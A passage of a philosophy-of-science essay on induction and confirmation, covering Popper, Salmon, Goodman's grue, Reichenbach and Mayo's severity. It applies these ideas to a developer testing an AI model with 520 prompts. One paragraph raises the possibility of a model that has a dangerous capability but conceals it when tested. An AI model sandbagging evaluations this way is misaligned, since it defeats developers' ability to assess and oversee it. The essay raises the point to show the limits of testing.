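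Even with a sensible prior, the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is *false* can be hard to estimate. Suppose the hypothesis is that light consists of waves. If it is false, light might consist of particles, or of something that nobody has thought of yet. Salmon follows the philosopher Abner Shimony in putting all the unconsidered possibilities into a "catchall hypothesis". He thinks that estimating how probable the evidence would be on the catchall amounts to guessing the future history of science. He therefore advises scientists to compare named rivals. For two theories, T1 and T2, the odds form becomes:

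P(T1|E) / P(T2|E) = [P(T1) / P(T2)] × [P(E|T1) / P(E|T2)]

The catchall doesn't appear in the comparison, which Salmon illustrates with three theories of the heavens. In Ptolemy's system, everything circles the earth, and Venus should always look like a crescent. In Copernicus's system, the earth circles the sun, and Venus should also look nearly full at times. Galileo's telescope showed that it does. But if the earth moves, the stars should seem to shift a little during the year, and no astronomer of the time could detect a shift. Copernicans could explain this only by supposing that the stars were almost unimaginably far away, which seemed implausible then. Tycho Brahe's system fitted both observations, because in it the planets circle the sun while the sun circles a stationary earth. Salmon thinks Tycho's system was clearly the best theory available before Newton, although the Copernicans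 were right about the distance of the stars.

If two rival hypotheses both guarantee the evidence, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the evidence can't favor either one. This seriously limits safety tests. A null result counts strongly against "The model has the capability and shows it when tested." But it does almost nothing to separate "The model lacks the capability" from "The model has it but conceals it when tested", because we would expect a null result from either. Separating them requires a different kind of test, whose result would probably differ between the two.

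Salmon's method also shows only which of two theories is more probable, not how probable either one is. That may be enough for a physicist choosing what to work on, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs the probability that it is dangerous. To get that, the developer has to estimate how likely a null result would be across all the ways a model could have the capability, including ways that nobody has considered.

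### Predictions and facts already known

The wave theory of light implies that the shadow of a small disc has a bright spot at its centre. Siméon Denis Poisson deduced this in about 1818 as an objection to Augustin Fresnel's version of the theory, but François Arago tried the experiment and saw the spot. When Salmon showed the spot to an introductory class, one student suspected that the ball bearing casting the shadow had a hole through it. The spot is certain if the wave theory is true but very improbable if a rival theory is true. The likelihood ratio is therefore large, so by Bayes's theorem the observation strongly confirms the wave theory.

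Many people also think it matters that the prediction came first. The nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell held that a theory deserves special trust when it predicts facts of a different kind from those it was designed to explain. Lakatos's standard for a progressive research programme rests on a similar idea. John Stuart Mill replied to Whewell that such predictions mainly impress the uninformed, and Keynes agreed with Mill. On this view, a theory fits a set of facts equally well whichever came first. Bayes's theorem seems to support this view, because it has no term for timing.

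But a simple reading of the theorem gives known facts too little weight. In 1915, Einstein used general relativity to explain why Mercury's orbit shifts by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers had known about this extra shift for decades, and physicists regarded the explanation as one of general relativity's great successes. Yet on the simple reading, a fact that everyone already knows has a probability of 1, so it can't raise the probability of anything. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence.

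Daniel Garber and Richard Jeffrey suggested that Einstein became more confident because he discovered, by doing the calculation, that his theory *implied* the 43 seconds. Earman and Salmon object that this describes Einstein's psychology. If historians found a manuscript showing that he had seen the implication at once, we would still think that Mercury's orbit supported his theory. Another suggestion is to use the probability that people would have given the fact if they hadn't known it, though that probability is often hard to determine.

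John Worrall, a student of Lakatos, argued that a fact's support for a theory depends on how the theorist used the fact. If Einstein had adjusted his theory until it gave 43 seconds, the agreement would not have tested it. He didn't, so the agreement counts even though the fact was old. Worrall also found that the French Academy's report on Fresnel's work gave the bright spot no more weight than Fresnel's explanation of known diffraction patterns. The same distinction applies to AI. If a developer adjusts a filter until it blocks 520 known prompts, its success on those prompts is little evidence that it will block others. That success is stronger evidence if the developer never used the prompts to build the filter, even if the prompts are years old.

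Patrick Maher (1988) used a coin-toss example to argue that predicting results supports a hypothesis more than fitting it to known results does. One person watches 99 tosses, writes down the results, and then predicts the 100th. Another correctly predicts all 99 in advance and then predicts the 100th. Both have a hypothesis that fits the 99 known results, but nearly everyone would bet with the second person. He reasoned that a run of correct predictions is evidence that the predictor has a reliable method, which is a reason to trust the next prediction.

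Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober (2004) gave a more limited defence. Making a curve more complicated can always bring it closer to a set of measurements, but it may then fit accidental errors and predict badly, which statisticians call overfitting. A theorist who already has all the data may have overfitted them, whereas one who correctly predicts half of them from the other half probably hasn't. If we know that the first theorist took precautions against overfitting, the second loses this advantage, and the first's theory may be better because it is based on more data.

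Maher, Hitchcock and Sober can therefore agree with Mill that timing has no value in itself, since on their accounts it is indirect evidence of how someone reached a hypothesis. Anyone who could see exactly how a developer had built a model and chosen its tests wouldn't need to know whether a prediction came before the result. Outsiders usually can't see this process, so a developer who states in advance what a test will show gives them information that a report written afterwards doesn't.

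### Popper against inductive probability

Popper thought that no calculation of this kind could amount to induction. One of his arguments was that in an infinite universe the prior probability of any universal law is zero. *Popper's falsification and corroboration from the statistical perspectives* (2020) treats this as a main reason for his rejection of probabilistic induction. If the prior is zero, no evidence can raise it, because Bayes's theorem multiplies the prior odds by a likelihood ratio, and zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Popper assumed that the instances of a law are independent and that each has the same probability, less than 1. If each has a probability of 99%, the chance that 1,000 in a row agree with the law is about one in 23,000, and the chance approaches zero as the number of instances grows.

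Popper's argument assumes that instances are independent, so that seeing 1,000 black ravens makes no difference to the probability that the next will be black. Inductivists deny this, so the argument assumes what it needs to prove. Popper replied that anyone who rejects independence must believe in something like a causal connection between the instances. Earman and Salmon answer that one observation can be evidence about another without causing it. They also point out that giving a law a probability of zero means being certain that it has an exception, which is odd for a sceptic.

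Even if Popper were right about universal laws, the developer could still learn about the next few cases. Suppose that before testing a model, the developer considers every rate of harmful responses from 0% to 100% equally likely, and that requests in use resemble the test prompts. After n harmless responses, the probability that the next m are all harmless is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The 520 clean responses from the opening example therefore raise the probability that the next response is harmless from 50% to 99.8%. The probability that the next 10,000 are all harmless is about 5%, and if the number of future requests is unlimited, the probability that the model never responds harmfully remains zero, as Popper said.

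In *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*, Popper and Miller (1983) argued that even when evidence raises a hypothesis's probability, the rise isn't inductive support. Their argument starts from the fact that any hypothesis H is logically equivalent to two claims taken together, "H or E" and "H or not-E". The evidence E guarantees the first, so Popper and Miller regarded the second as the part of H that goes beyond the evidence. The change in H's probability is the sum of the changes in the probabilities of these two claims, and E never raises the probability of the second.

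In the earlier example, let H now be "The model lacks the capability", and let E be a null result from the test with the 90% detection rate. The null result raises the probability of H from 80% to 97.4%. The probability of "H or E" rises from 82% to 100%, because the developer now knows that E is true. The probability of "H or not-E" falls from 98% to 97.4%, because the null result rules out one way it could have been true. Popper and Miller concluded that the evidence supports only the part of the hypothesis that it already implies, and counts against the rest.

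The arithmetic is correct, and Bayesians accept it. Jeffrey objected that nobody would normally regard "H or not-E" as the part of H that goes beyond the evidence. If H is "All ravens are black" and E is that the first 100 are black, the part beyond the evidence is surely that all the *other* ravens are black. Evidence can support claims of that sort. On the assumptions used for the 520 prompts, the probability that ten untested requests will all get harmless responses rises from 9% before the test to 98% after it.

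Eells (1988), in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, accepted the division but denied that support for the first part, "H or E", is purely deductive. He compared two cases with the same logical relations. In one, the evidence raises the probability of H from 50% to 60%, and in the other it lowers it from 70% to 60%. "H or not-E" falls from 80% to 60% in both cases, so the difference must come from "H or E", which rises from 70% to 100% in the first case and from 90% to 100% in the second. Logic alone can't account for this difference, because the logic is the same in both cases. Eells concluded that the size of the rise is a matter of learning from experience, even if the final 100% follows deductively.

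J. Michael Dunn and Geoffrey Hellman replied by dividing H differently, into "H and E" or "H and not-E". The evidence refutes the second possibility, so all the positive support must go to the first, which the evidence doesn't guarantee. On this division, the deductive part of the change is negative and the inductive part is positive, the reverse of what Popper and Miller found. The result evidently depends on how we choose to divide the hypothesis. The developer needs the probability that the model has the capability, and doesn't have to divide the hypothesis to get it. However, *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) still treats the fall in the probability of "H or not-E" as a real defect of Bayesian inference, and proposes a different way of representing uncertainty that avoids it for some hypotheses.

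Another of Popper's arguments is harder to answer. *Proof of the impossibility of probabilistic induction* (2021) restates it using two rival generalisations that both imply everything observed so far, such as "All swans are white" and "All swans are white until tomorrow and black from then on". Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue" raises the same kind of problem. Every white swan seen today raises the probability of both generalisations, but the ratio between their probabilities doesn't change. Popper found this "shattering". Salmon derived the same result for any two theories that both guarantee the evidence. Evidence is still useful, since one swan seen tomorrow will distinguish between the two generalisations, but until then any preference for the first has to come from the prior probabilities.

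The rules of probability don't require those priors to favour a uniform world. Earman and Salmon describe two ways of assigning them for a world that contains only three objects, each of which may or may not have some property. Under Carnap's assignment, the probability that the next object has the property rises from one half to two thirds after one object is found to have it, and to three quarters after two. Under another, which Arthur Burks discussed, it falls from one half to two fifths and then to one quarter. Someone who used the second assignment would become more worried about a model with every test it passed, without breaking any rule of probability. Salmon would reject those priors because experience shows which kinds of hypotheses tend to succeed. But relying on that experience means assuming that the same kinds will go on succeeding, and Hume had asked what justifies that assumption.

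## Does surviving tests justify relying on a claim's predictions?

Popper thought scientists could escape Hume's argument by never inferring the future from the past. But people have to act on predictions, and most of us would rather cross a bridge designed with well-tested mechanics than one designed with numerology. From the 1950s to the 1980s, Salmon pressed Popper to explain why this preference is rational if passing tests gives a theory no inductive support. Salmon called this the problem of rational prediction, and Carvalho (2011), in *Popper e o problema da predição prática*, thinks it may still be the main difficulty for Popper's view.

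### Salmon's dilemma

In *Rational Prediction*, Salmon (1981) tells a story about a physicist who, while waiting for his plane to take off, asked a boy which way the boy's helium balloon would move when the plane accelerated. The boy thought it would move towards the back. The physicist predicted that it would move forward, and a stewardess bet him a miniature bottle of Scotch that he was wrong. He won, because the cabin air is heavier than helium and pushes the balloon forward as the air presses towards the back.

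People in the story wanted a prediction for different reasons. The boy was curious, and even a wild guess can satisfy curiosity for a while. The prediction also tested the hypothesis that everything free to move in the cabin moves backwards, and the balloon's motion refuted it. A false prediction can be as useful in a test as a true one. But the physicist had made a bet, so he needed his prediction to be true. Salmon's problem is about predictions like the physicist's, where someone has to act and the result of the action depends on what happens next.

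Salmon put the problem to Popper's supporters at a London colloquium in 1965, in a paper published in 1968. Reports of past observations imply nothing about the future by themselves. To predict anything, we have to combine them with a general claim that covers the future too, as Popper agreed. Popper also held that we shouldn't use a refuted claim, since we would be reasoning from a premise we regard as false. But ruling out refuted claims usually leaves infinitely many others, which disagree about what will happen next. If we could pick any of them, we could predict whatever we liked. Popper's answer was to prefer the best corroborated claim, meaning the one that has stood up best to severe tests.

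Salmon replied that Popper faces a dilemma. If a theory's corroboration indicates anything about how well its next predictions will do, Popper is inferring the future from the past, which is induction. If it indicates nothing, it gives us no reason to choose one theory's predictions over another's, and science provides no rational basis for prediction.

Salmon at first assumed that Popper meant corroboration to be a guide to a theory's future performance. Popper and two of his defenders, John Watkins and Tom Settle, told him this was a misreading and that corroboration is only a report on past performance. Popper and his defenders therefore had to show that choosing theories by their past performance can be rational even if that performance is no evidence of how the theories will perform in the future.

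### "Nothing else to go on"

Watkins, a colleague of Popper's at the London School of Economics, replied in the same 1968 volume. He imagined someone who has to act on one of two incompatible hypotheses and has no practical reason to favour either. Doing nothing would also be a choice with consequences. Watkins thought this person would be rational to choose the better corroborated hypothesis, "since he has nothing else to go on".

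Salmon answered that the person could choose in many other ways, such as tossing a coin, or picking the hypothesis with fewer letters or the one that comes first alphabetically. Watkins presumably meant that the person has no other *rational* basis for choosing. But this assumes that corroboration is a rational basis, which is what Watkins had to show, and it doesn't follow from every other method being irrational.

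Popper had similarly argued in *Objective Knowledge* that acting on the results of science is not irrational, because no other method is more rational than critical discussion. Salmon pointed out that a sceptic like Hume could agree, since if no method of prediction has any rational justification, none is more rational than science. But science would then be no more rational than consulting Chinese fortune cookies.

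Popper gave a fuller answer in 1974, in a volume of essays on his philosophy. He distinguished between relying on a theory, which he thought we shouldn't do because nobody can show that a theory is true, and preferring it. Since we have to choose, he argued, we should prefer the best-tested theory as a basis for action. That theory "appears to be the best so far" in the light of critical discussion, and Popper knew of nothing more rational than such discussion.

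Salmon asked what a well-corroborated theory is best for. Popper distinguished between the preferences of a theorist and those of a person who has to act. The theorist wants a bold, informative theory, and may learn a lot when one of its predictions fails. If an engineer's prediction fails, a bridge may collapse. Salmon was willing to grant, for the sake of argument, that corroboration is a good guide for the theorist. But Popper had insisted that corroboration implies nothing about future performance, so Salmon couldn't see why it should also be a good guide for the engineer, and he complained that Popper's side had given him "the run-around".

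He was asking for some reason to think that the better corroborated theory is more likely to predict correctly, not for a guarantee that it will. Popper could call the choice "rational" simply because it follows a critical discussion, but we would still need to know whether people who choose that way tend to predict correctly.

Popper also tried considering the decision itself instead of the theory behind it. Suppose someone proposes a medical treatment. If we are rational, we want the proposal to survive the hardest criticism we can find, and critics will use the best-tested theories available. A proposal made without considering those theories will fail under this criticism, and it is rational to adopt one that survives. Popper saw that someone could ask why critics should use modern medicine instead of phrenology, the old practice of judging character from the shape of the skull. He answered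 that we should adopt critical methods that have themselves withstood severe criticism. He admitted that this leads to an infinite regress, but thought it was harmless.

In Salmon's view, this answer assumed what was in dispute, since Popper was defending his philosophy by appealing to it. Salmon had found a similar fault in the work of the philosopher Max Black, who used an inductive rule to argue from its past successes that it would work next time. Black denied that this was circular, because the conclusion wasn't among the premises. Salmon replied with a parallel argument that uses affirming the consequent, the fallacy of inferring A from "If A then B" and B, to conclude that affirming the consequent is valid. If affirming the consequent is valid, the argument goes, then coal is black. Coal is black, so affirming the consequent is valid. If a bad rule can pass its own test, passing is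 no evidence that a rule is good, and this applies to Popper's critical method as much as to Black's rule.

### Predictive content and predictive import

Popper objected to Salmon's description of corroboration as having "predictive import". He said that theories have predictive import but statements about their corroboration don't. In his view, those statements do "motivate and justify our preference" for some theories over others.

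In Salmon's terms, a statement has predictive content if it implies something about the future. "All ravens are black" does, because it implies that the next raven will be black, whereas "This theory has passed every test up to today" does not. Something can have predictive import without implying any statement, if it affects what we should expect. "No smoking, please" is a request, so it is neither true nor false, but it has predictive import if it leads people in the room not to smoke.

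Salmon agreed with Popper that a statement about corroboration has no predictive content. But Popper also told people to use the best corroborated theory when making practical decisions. Anyone who follows this instruction will make different predictions from someone who follows the opposite one, so the instruction greatly affects what people predict. Salmon wanted a reason to follow it. Popper couldn't supply one by repeating that corroboration is only about the past, because that limitation is why the instruction needed a defence.

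Salmon suspected that Popper's realism made it seem obvious to him that we should choose the best-tested theory. Popper had written that a realist who believes in an external world also believes in regularities. Salmon thought that if Popper was assuming that nature is regular, his view was closer to traditional inductivism than he admitted. *Criticism of Salmon on Popper*, a blog post defending Popper, replies that believing in regularities doesn't make anyone an inductivist. The post is right that this belief doesn't specify which regularities exist, or whether the ones we have seen so far are among them. But then Popper's realism can't explain why we should choose the best-tested theory.

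### Goodman's emeralds

Salmon said that many incompatible claims can survive the same tests. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how to produce as many as we like. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), he invented the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before some future time, such as midnight tonight, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then.

An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before tomorrow, or if it is blue and no one does. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue, so "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" have passed exactly the same tests. But the first claim implies that an emerald first dug up tomorrow will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue. We could make other rivals by choosing a different time or replacing blue with red.

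Popper's measure of corroboration gives the two claims the same score. He assigned every universal law a prior probability of zero, and with that prior his formula gives equal scores to any two laws that imply all the evidence. We therefore can't decide what colour to expect tomorrow by preferring the best corroborated claim.

We can't exclude "grue" just because its definition mentions a time, since whether a definition has to mention a time depends on which words we start with. Goodman showed this by defining another word, "bleen", for blue things that someone examines before midnight and green things that nobody examines before midnight. People who grew up using "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a time to define "green". For them, a thing is green if someone examines it before midnight and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen.

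Popper's supporters can object that the grue claim is a bad theory for other reasons. In the discussion under *Criticism of Salmon on Popper*, Alan Forrester argues that a theory must not only be compatible with the facts but also be easy to criticise and be a good explanation. "Poseidon makes the sea rough" isn't a good explanation because it doesn't explain how Poseidon does it. Similarly, the grue claim doesn't explain why emeralds should be one colour before midnight and another afterwards, which gives a theorist a reason to ignore it. But someone relying on a prediction about tomorrow's emeralds needs a reason to think that good explanations predict better than bad ones. The obvious reason is that they have done so in the past, but Popper can't use it because he rejects induction.

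The example is also a problem for defenders of induction. Under a simple inductive rule, if all the observed emeralds have some property, we should expect the next one to have it. We should then expect a green emerald tomorrow if we apply the rule to "green", but a blue one if we apply it to "grue". Carvalho notes that Popper cited Goodman's result as an inductivist's admission that there are no rules of inductive inference. Carvalho concludes only that such rules need some help from outside logic. Goodman proposed preferring words that people have often used in successful generalisations, such as "green" rather than "grue". This plausibly describes how we choose, but it again relies on past success.

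### Can criticism replace justification?

David Miller, who co-wrote the 1983 argument against inductive probability with Popper, developed Popper's suggestion that we should criticise proposals instead of justifying them. In *Critical Rationalism* (1994) and *Out of Error* (2006), he argued that people making a decision want it to be right and don't also need it to be justified. Finding reasons for a good proposal doesn't make it better, but criticism can show that a bad one is bad.

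This view is attractive because it lets us make decisions without first justifying every premise. *Criticism of Salmon on Popper* points out that any argument that justifies a decision has premises, which would need arguments of their own, and so on without end, so we would never decide anything if we had to justify them all first. Engineers can instead use the best available aerodynamics to find faults in a proposed aircraft, test the parts in a wind tunnel, and fit a flight recorder to find out what went wrong if it crashes.

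But criticism needs premises too, and choosing them raises Salmon's problem again. In the comments on Forrester's post *Salmon on rational prediction*, one reader imagined someone on an upper floor who can take the lift or jump out of the window. The reader said that if the lift's past record tells us nothing about the future, she might as well toss a coin. Forrester replied that an unrefuted theory implies that jumping may hurt her, and that the idea that she can jump safely is refuted because it contradicts that theory.

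Another theory is that things fall until noon today and float afterwards. If it is still morning, nobody has refuted this theory either. It implies that she can jump safely this afternoon, so under Forrester's rule it refutes the idea that jumping will hurt her. Since each theory "refutes" the other, we need a reason to prefer the first when we criticise her plan. Forrester can again say that the second explains nothing, but a jumper needs to know which theory is right about this afternoon, even if that theory explains very little.

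Frederick (2020), in *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction*, agrees with Popper that nobody can justify a theory, but concludes that Popper's advice to act on the best-tested theory contradicts the rest of his philosophy. Popper encouraged scientists to try to refute even the best-tested theory, which means trying to do things that the theory rules out. According to Frederick, Galileo built a telescope although the best optical theory of the time implied it was impossible, and Thomas Edison made an electric light that scientists had unanimously thought impossible. Since their actions were rational, he argues, rationality doesn't require us to act on the best-tested theory, but permits us to act either on it or against it.

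Frederick's position is consistent, but it concedes most of what Salmon said. Frederick notes that someone who wants to refute Galileo's law of falling bodies can do so without jumping from a tenth-storey window. This is sensible, but it relies on expecting the jump to end badly. His examples also involve people trying to discover or invent something, for whom failure would have been informative or at least not very harmful. Salmon's engineer wants the bridge to stay up, and needs a reason to design it with one theory instead of another.

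### Reasonable beliefs without evidence for them

Alan Musgrave, another philosopher in Popper's tradition, tried to separate reasons for believing something from reasons for thinking it true. In Carvalho's account, Musgrave thinks Popper's critics and Hume's sceptic both assume that a belief is reasonable only if someone has shown its content to be true or probable. Popper can accept that nobody can show this for a claim that goes beyond the evidence, and still say that believing the claim may be reasonable.

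Musgrave compares believing a well-tested hypothesis to believing what we see. If I see a table, I believe there is a table in front of me. I don't infer this from other beliefs. My experience causes the belief and makes it reasonable. But Musgrave denies that the experience is evidence for the statement "There is a table in front of me", because in his view only another statement can be a reason for a statement. Similarly, surviving severe tests makes a hypothesis reasonable to believe, but isn't a reason for its truth. So an engineer who has to predict whether a bridge will hold can reasonably believe the theory behind the prediction, and Popper doesn't have to accept induction.

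Carvalho argues that this doesn't work whichever kind of reasonableness Musgrave means. If he means that believing the hypothesis is practically reasonable, because we have to believe something to act, he hasn't given the engineer any reason to think the bridge will hold. If he means that believing it is a reasonable way to get at the truth, surviving tests must be some indication that the hypothesis is true, so corroboration gives us information about the future after all.

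In ordinary cases, I see a table because one is there, which is why seeing it is such a good reason to believe it is there. If surviving tests were similarly connected to a theory's truth, survival would be a good reason to believe the theory. Musgrave needs some such connection to make his comparison convincing, but Popper's rejection of induction prevents Musgrave from asserting one.

### Admitting a little induction

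Some of Popper's allies thought he should accept a weak form of induction. In 1974, Imre Lakatos asked him for a "whiff" of inductivism. Popper had given scientists rules for proposing and rejecting theories, but Lakatos thought these were only the rules of a game unless some principle connected winning the game with getting closer to the truth. He suggested adding the conjecture that better-corroborated theories tend to be closer to the truth, though he thought nobody could prove it.

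Popper partly accepted this. He replied that it would be a very improbable coincidence for Einstein's theory to make such precise and successful predictions if there were no truth in it, and he allowed that there might be a "whiff" of inductivism in this argument. But he continued to deny that science uses induction.

Appealing to closeness to the truth doesn't let Popper avoid induction. Carvalho considers the argument that replacing a refuted theory removes at least one error, so the new theory must be closer to the truth. But scientists can make mistakes about what they observe, and may reject a theory that was true. Even when they do remove an error, the new theory may contain others that the old one didn't. Popper's definition of closeness to the truth is also faulty. In 1974, Miller and the Czech philosopher Pavel Tichý independently showed that under this definition no false theory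 can be closer to the truth than another. Other definitions avoid this result, but someone who uses them still needs a reason to think that the theory closer to the truth so far will make better predictions next time.

Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher, criticised Popper in the same 1974 volume. He argued that when scientists accept a law, they recommend that others rely on it, often for practical purposes. If calling a law well corroborated doesn't imply any such recommendation, scientists can never tell anyone that a law is safe to rely on, and science has no practical importance. Putnam thought that induction is simply testing ideas in practice and relying on the successful ones, and that it needs no outside foundation. This is a good description of what people do, though it won't satisfy someone who asks, as Hume did, why the practice should go on working.

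Watkins returned to the problem in *Science and Scepticism* (1984) and later papers, where he compared two general policies, acting on the better corroborated hypothesis and acting against it. He thought evidence could favour the first policy without induction. *Watkins and the pragmatic problem of induction* (1989) finds a gap in his argument, which is easier to see with numbers. Suppose that people have faced 1,000 choices, that following corroboration worked better in 900 of them, and that they will face another 1,000. The opposite policy can be better over all 2,000 choices only if it works better in more than 900 of the next 1,000. The past record counts against the claim that it is better overall by simple arithmetic, because the opposite policy is already far behind.

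But for someone who has to act now, the relevant claim is that the opposite policy will do better *from now on*, not over the whole of history. This requires only that it win more than half of the next 1,000 choices, and the past record counts against that only if we assume that the future will resemble the past. *Watkins and the pragmatic problem of induction* therefore concludes that Watkins's argument against the claim about the future presupposes induction.

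Worrall (1989), in *Why both Popper and Watkins fail to solve the problem of induction*, also rejects Watkins's solution. We would call an engineer irresponsible if she ignored well-tested mechanics and her bridge fell down. Worrall asks what such firm judgments can be based on, given that no amount of evidence lets us deduce that accepted generalisations will continue to hold. Élie Zahar, a philosopher of science close to Popper's tradition, thought that theoretical science could do without an inductive principle but that technology needed the idea of reliability.

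Watkins eventually accused Popper of relying on induction through his ideas about corroboration and closeness to the truth. *Against Watkins* (Taliga 2004) defends Popper by insisting that, on his theory, there is never a positive reason for any conjecture. If that reading is correct, as it may well be, Popper avoids induction but has no positive reason to expect that the best-tested theory will be right tomorrow.

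### Inductions that depend on local facts

Norton agrees with Salmon that falsificationists can't explain why it is rational to accept a prediction. His example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's prediction that continued human emissions will cause further warming. The prediction is meant to be rational to believe and therefore prudent to act on. Governments would be hard to persuade if scientists could tell them only that nobody had refuted it yet. He adds that Popper needs rational predictions even to decide which tests are severe, because a test's severity depends on what we should expect without the theory.

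Norton thinks philosophers went wrong in the 1930s by looking for a universal rule of induction. In his view, particular facts about a subject make particular inductions reasonable. Charles Darwin argued that nature can change a species over generations, much as pigeon breeders do by choosing which birds to breed. According to Norton, this is a good inference because pigeons and other animals pass traits on to their offspring, and because both breeders and natural conditions can affect which animals survive. No general rule about analogies makes it good.

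The same approach gives us a much better reason to prefer "green" to "grue" than the form of the word "green" does. Emeralds are green because of traces of chromium or vanadium in the crystal, and as far as chemists know, the effect of these elements on light doesn't depend on when someone first examines the stone.

But a sceptic can ask how chemists know that chromium will still have this effect tomorrow, since they have tested it only in the past. Chemists will appeal to further facts about atoms and light, which they also learned by induction. Norton accepts this. He thinks that in a mature science every claim has support from others in a tangled network, and that nobody needs to justify induction as a whole because each induction has its own justification. He argues that this network involves neither a harmful circle nor an endless regress. His account explains why a chemist who already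 accepts the rest of chemistry should expect a green emerald, but it would not persuade someone who doubts that any of the network will hold tomorrow. Norton might reasonably reply that nothing could.

### Salmon's own difficulty

Salmon demanded from Popper a reason to follow one policy for making predictions instead of another, but he needed one too. *Should We Attempt to Justify Induction?* (Salmon, 1957) defines an inductive rule broadly, as any non-deductive rule for reaching conclusions about matters of fact, provided that it doesn't lead from consistent premises to contradictions. By this definition, "Expect the opposite of what has usually happened" could also be an inductive rule, so an inductivist has to explain why we should use the familiar rules and not others.

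Salmon's teacher Hans Reichenbach had offered such an explanation. He agreed with Hume that we can't prove that induction will work, but argued that we should use it because it will work if any method will. This is called a pragmatic vindication. Reichenbach compared a scientist to a fisherman in an uncharted part of the sea. The fisherman doesn't know whether there are any fish, but he may catch some if he casts his net and will certainly catch none if he doesn't.

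The argument is more exact when we apply it to frequencies. Suppose we want to know the proportion of heads in an endless series of coin tosses. After *n* tosses with *m* heads, Reichenbach's rule is to estimate the long-run proportion as *m*/*n* and correct the estimate as the tosses continue. If the proportion approaches a limit, by the definition of a limit these estimates will eventually get and stay as close to it as we like. If it doesn't, there is no limit for any method to find. So we lose nothing by using the rule, and it will eventually succeed if success is possible.

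But infinitely many other rules have the same advantage. Suppose 600 of the first 1,000 tosses are heads. Reichenbach's rule gives an estimate of 60%. Another rule adds 300/*n* to the observed proportion, where *n* is the number of tosses, and caps the result at 100%. It gives 90%. After a million tosses, still 60% heads, the first rule gives 60% and the second gives 60.03%. The difference shrinks toward zero, so if the proportion has a limit, both estimates will converge to it. By changing the number added or subtracted, we can get any estimate we like from the first 1,000 tosses. Reichenbach's argument supports all these rules equally, and it sets no limit on how many tosses any of them will need.

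Salmon looked for further conditions to exclude the rivals. For example, the estimates for all possible outcomes should add up to 100%. The rule that adds 300/*n* breaks this condition, since it gives 90% for heads and 70% for tails. He also required that an estimate not depend on the language used to describe the outcomes. Conditions like these exclude many strange rules, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to narrow the choice to one. Salmon therefore had the same problem with rules that Popper had with theories, which is that too many survived.

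Norton also objects that the fisherman does have something to lose if he could have spent the time finding food elsewhere, so whether he should cast his net depends on his circumstances. And Norton doubts that scientists use induction for Reichenbach's reason. They use it because they trust it, whereas the fisherman casts his net because he has no better idea. The fisherman's reasoning is rather like that of Watkins, who thought people should act on corroboration because they have nothing else to go on.

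Salmon couldn't provide the justification he asked Popper for, but his objection doesn't depend on his being able to. Popper claimed to have solved the problem of induction and to have explained how science can be rational without induction. Salmon's objection to this claim would be just as good if nobody could justify induction. Carvalho concludes that induction and Popper's method are in the same position, because neither side can prove that its method leads to the truth, or even that it probably does. We can't stop making predictions while we wait for a proof, so Carvalho thinks that if it is rational to use one method for practical purposes, it is also rational to use the other.

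### The next case

Suppose a lift has made 1,000 journeys without its cable breaking, and someone wants to know whether to take it. Popper can say that the theory "the cable is sound" has survived every test so far and implies a safe journey. He can recommend acting on the theory and also testing it harder, such as by loading the lift with far more weight than it normally carries. But he can't say that the 1,000 journeys are a reason to expect the next one to be safe. Musgrave would add that it is reasonable to believe the cable is sound, though not because the journeys are evidence that it is.

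Salmon can say that the next journey will very probably be safe, based on the 1,000 journeys and on how similar cables have performed. He can also explain why there is more reason to expect a safe journey on the 1,001st trip than on the first. If a sceptic asks why past performance should be any guide, he can offer Reichenbach's argument, but that argument also supports rules that would lead him to expect the cable to break.

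Their answers also differ in whether they help someone decide how much to stake on a prediction. The physicist on the plane bet a miniature bottle of Scotch, but he might have refused to bet his house. To decide how much to stake, he needed to know how likely he was to be right, and not only which theory to prefer. A follower of Popper could put a probability into the theory itself, by conjecturing that the cable breaks on one journey in a million. But the conjecture that it breaks on one in 10,000 would also have survived 1,000 safe journeys, and so would the conjecture that it never breaks. Popper's preference for bold claims favours the conjecture that it never breaks, because a single break would refute it. Someone who acted on that conjecture would see no risk in staking everything on the next journey.

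## What makes a passed test worth something?

The lift's 1,000 safe journeys would be much weaker evidence that its cable is sound if the lift had been empty every time, because even a badly worn cable can hold an empty lift. Deborah Mayo builds her account of evidence on this kind of reasoning.

### The severity requirement

*Beyond Probabilism and Performance* (Mayo, 2018) starts with the minimum requirement that data agreeing with a claim are no evidence for it if the method was almost bound to produce such agreement, whether or not the claim is true. Mayo's example is a set of clinical trials at Duke University, in which over 100 patients signed up for chemotherapy chosen by a predictive model. Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins, who built the model, reported that it had passed its checks. A student revealed that they had kept only the samples that best fitted the model and removed more than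 half of the originals. When researchers elsewhere kept the test data separate from the data used to build the model, its predictions were no better than chance.

Mayo also holds that passing a test is evidence for a claim if the test was highly capable of finding flaws in the claim and found few or none. Data therefore support a claim to the extent that they agree with it and the test would probably have produced a worse result if the claim were false. *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (Mayo, 2025) still defines evidence this way. The probability describes the test. It is how often the test would give a worse result if someone repeated it many times on a system for which the claim is false.

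Suppose the developer's 520 prompts are independent trials, each with the same chance of a harmful response. The developer sees no harmful responses and claims that the harm rate is below 0.6%. If the claim is false, the rate is 0.6% or more. At exactly 0.6%, the chance of 520 harmless responses is 0.994 to the power of 520, or about 0.04, so the chance of at least one harmful response is about 0.96. This chance is greater at higher rates. The claim has therefore passed with a severity of about 0.96.

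The claim that the rate is below 0.1% has passed with a severity of only about 0.41, because a model with a rate of exactly 0.1% has a 59% chance of producing no harmful responses. As *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* explains, severity applies to a particular claim about the size of an effect, so we can't give one figure for the whole test. A single failure would still leave the test useful. With one harmful response in 520, the claim "below 0.6%" would have a severity of about 0.82, which is the chance of getting two or more harmful responses at a rate of 0.6%.

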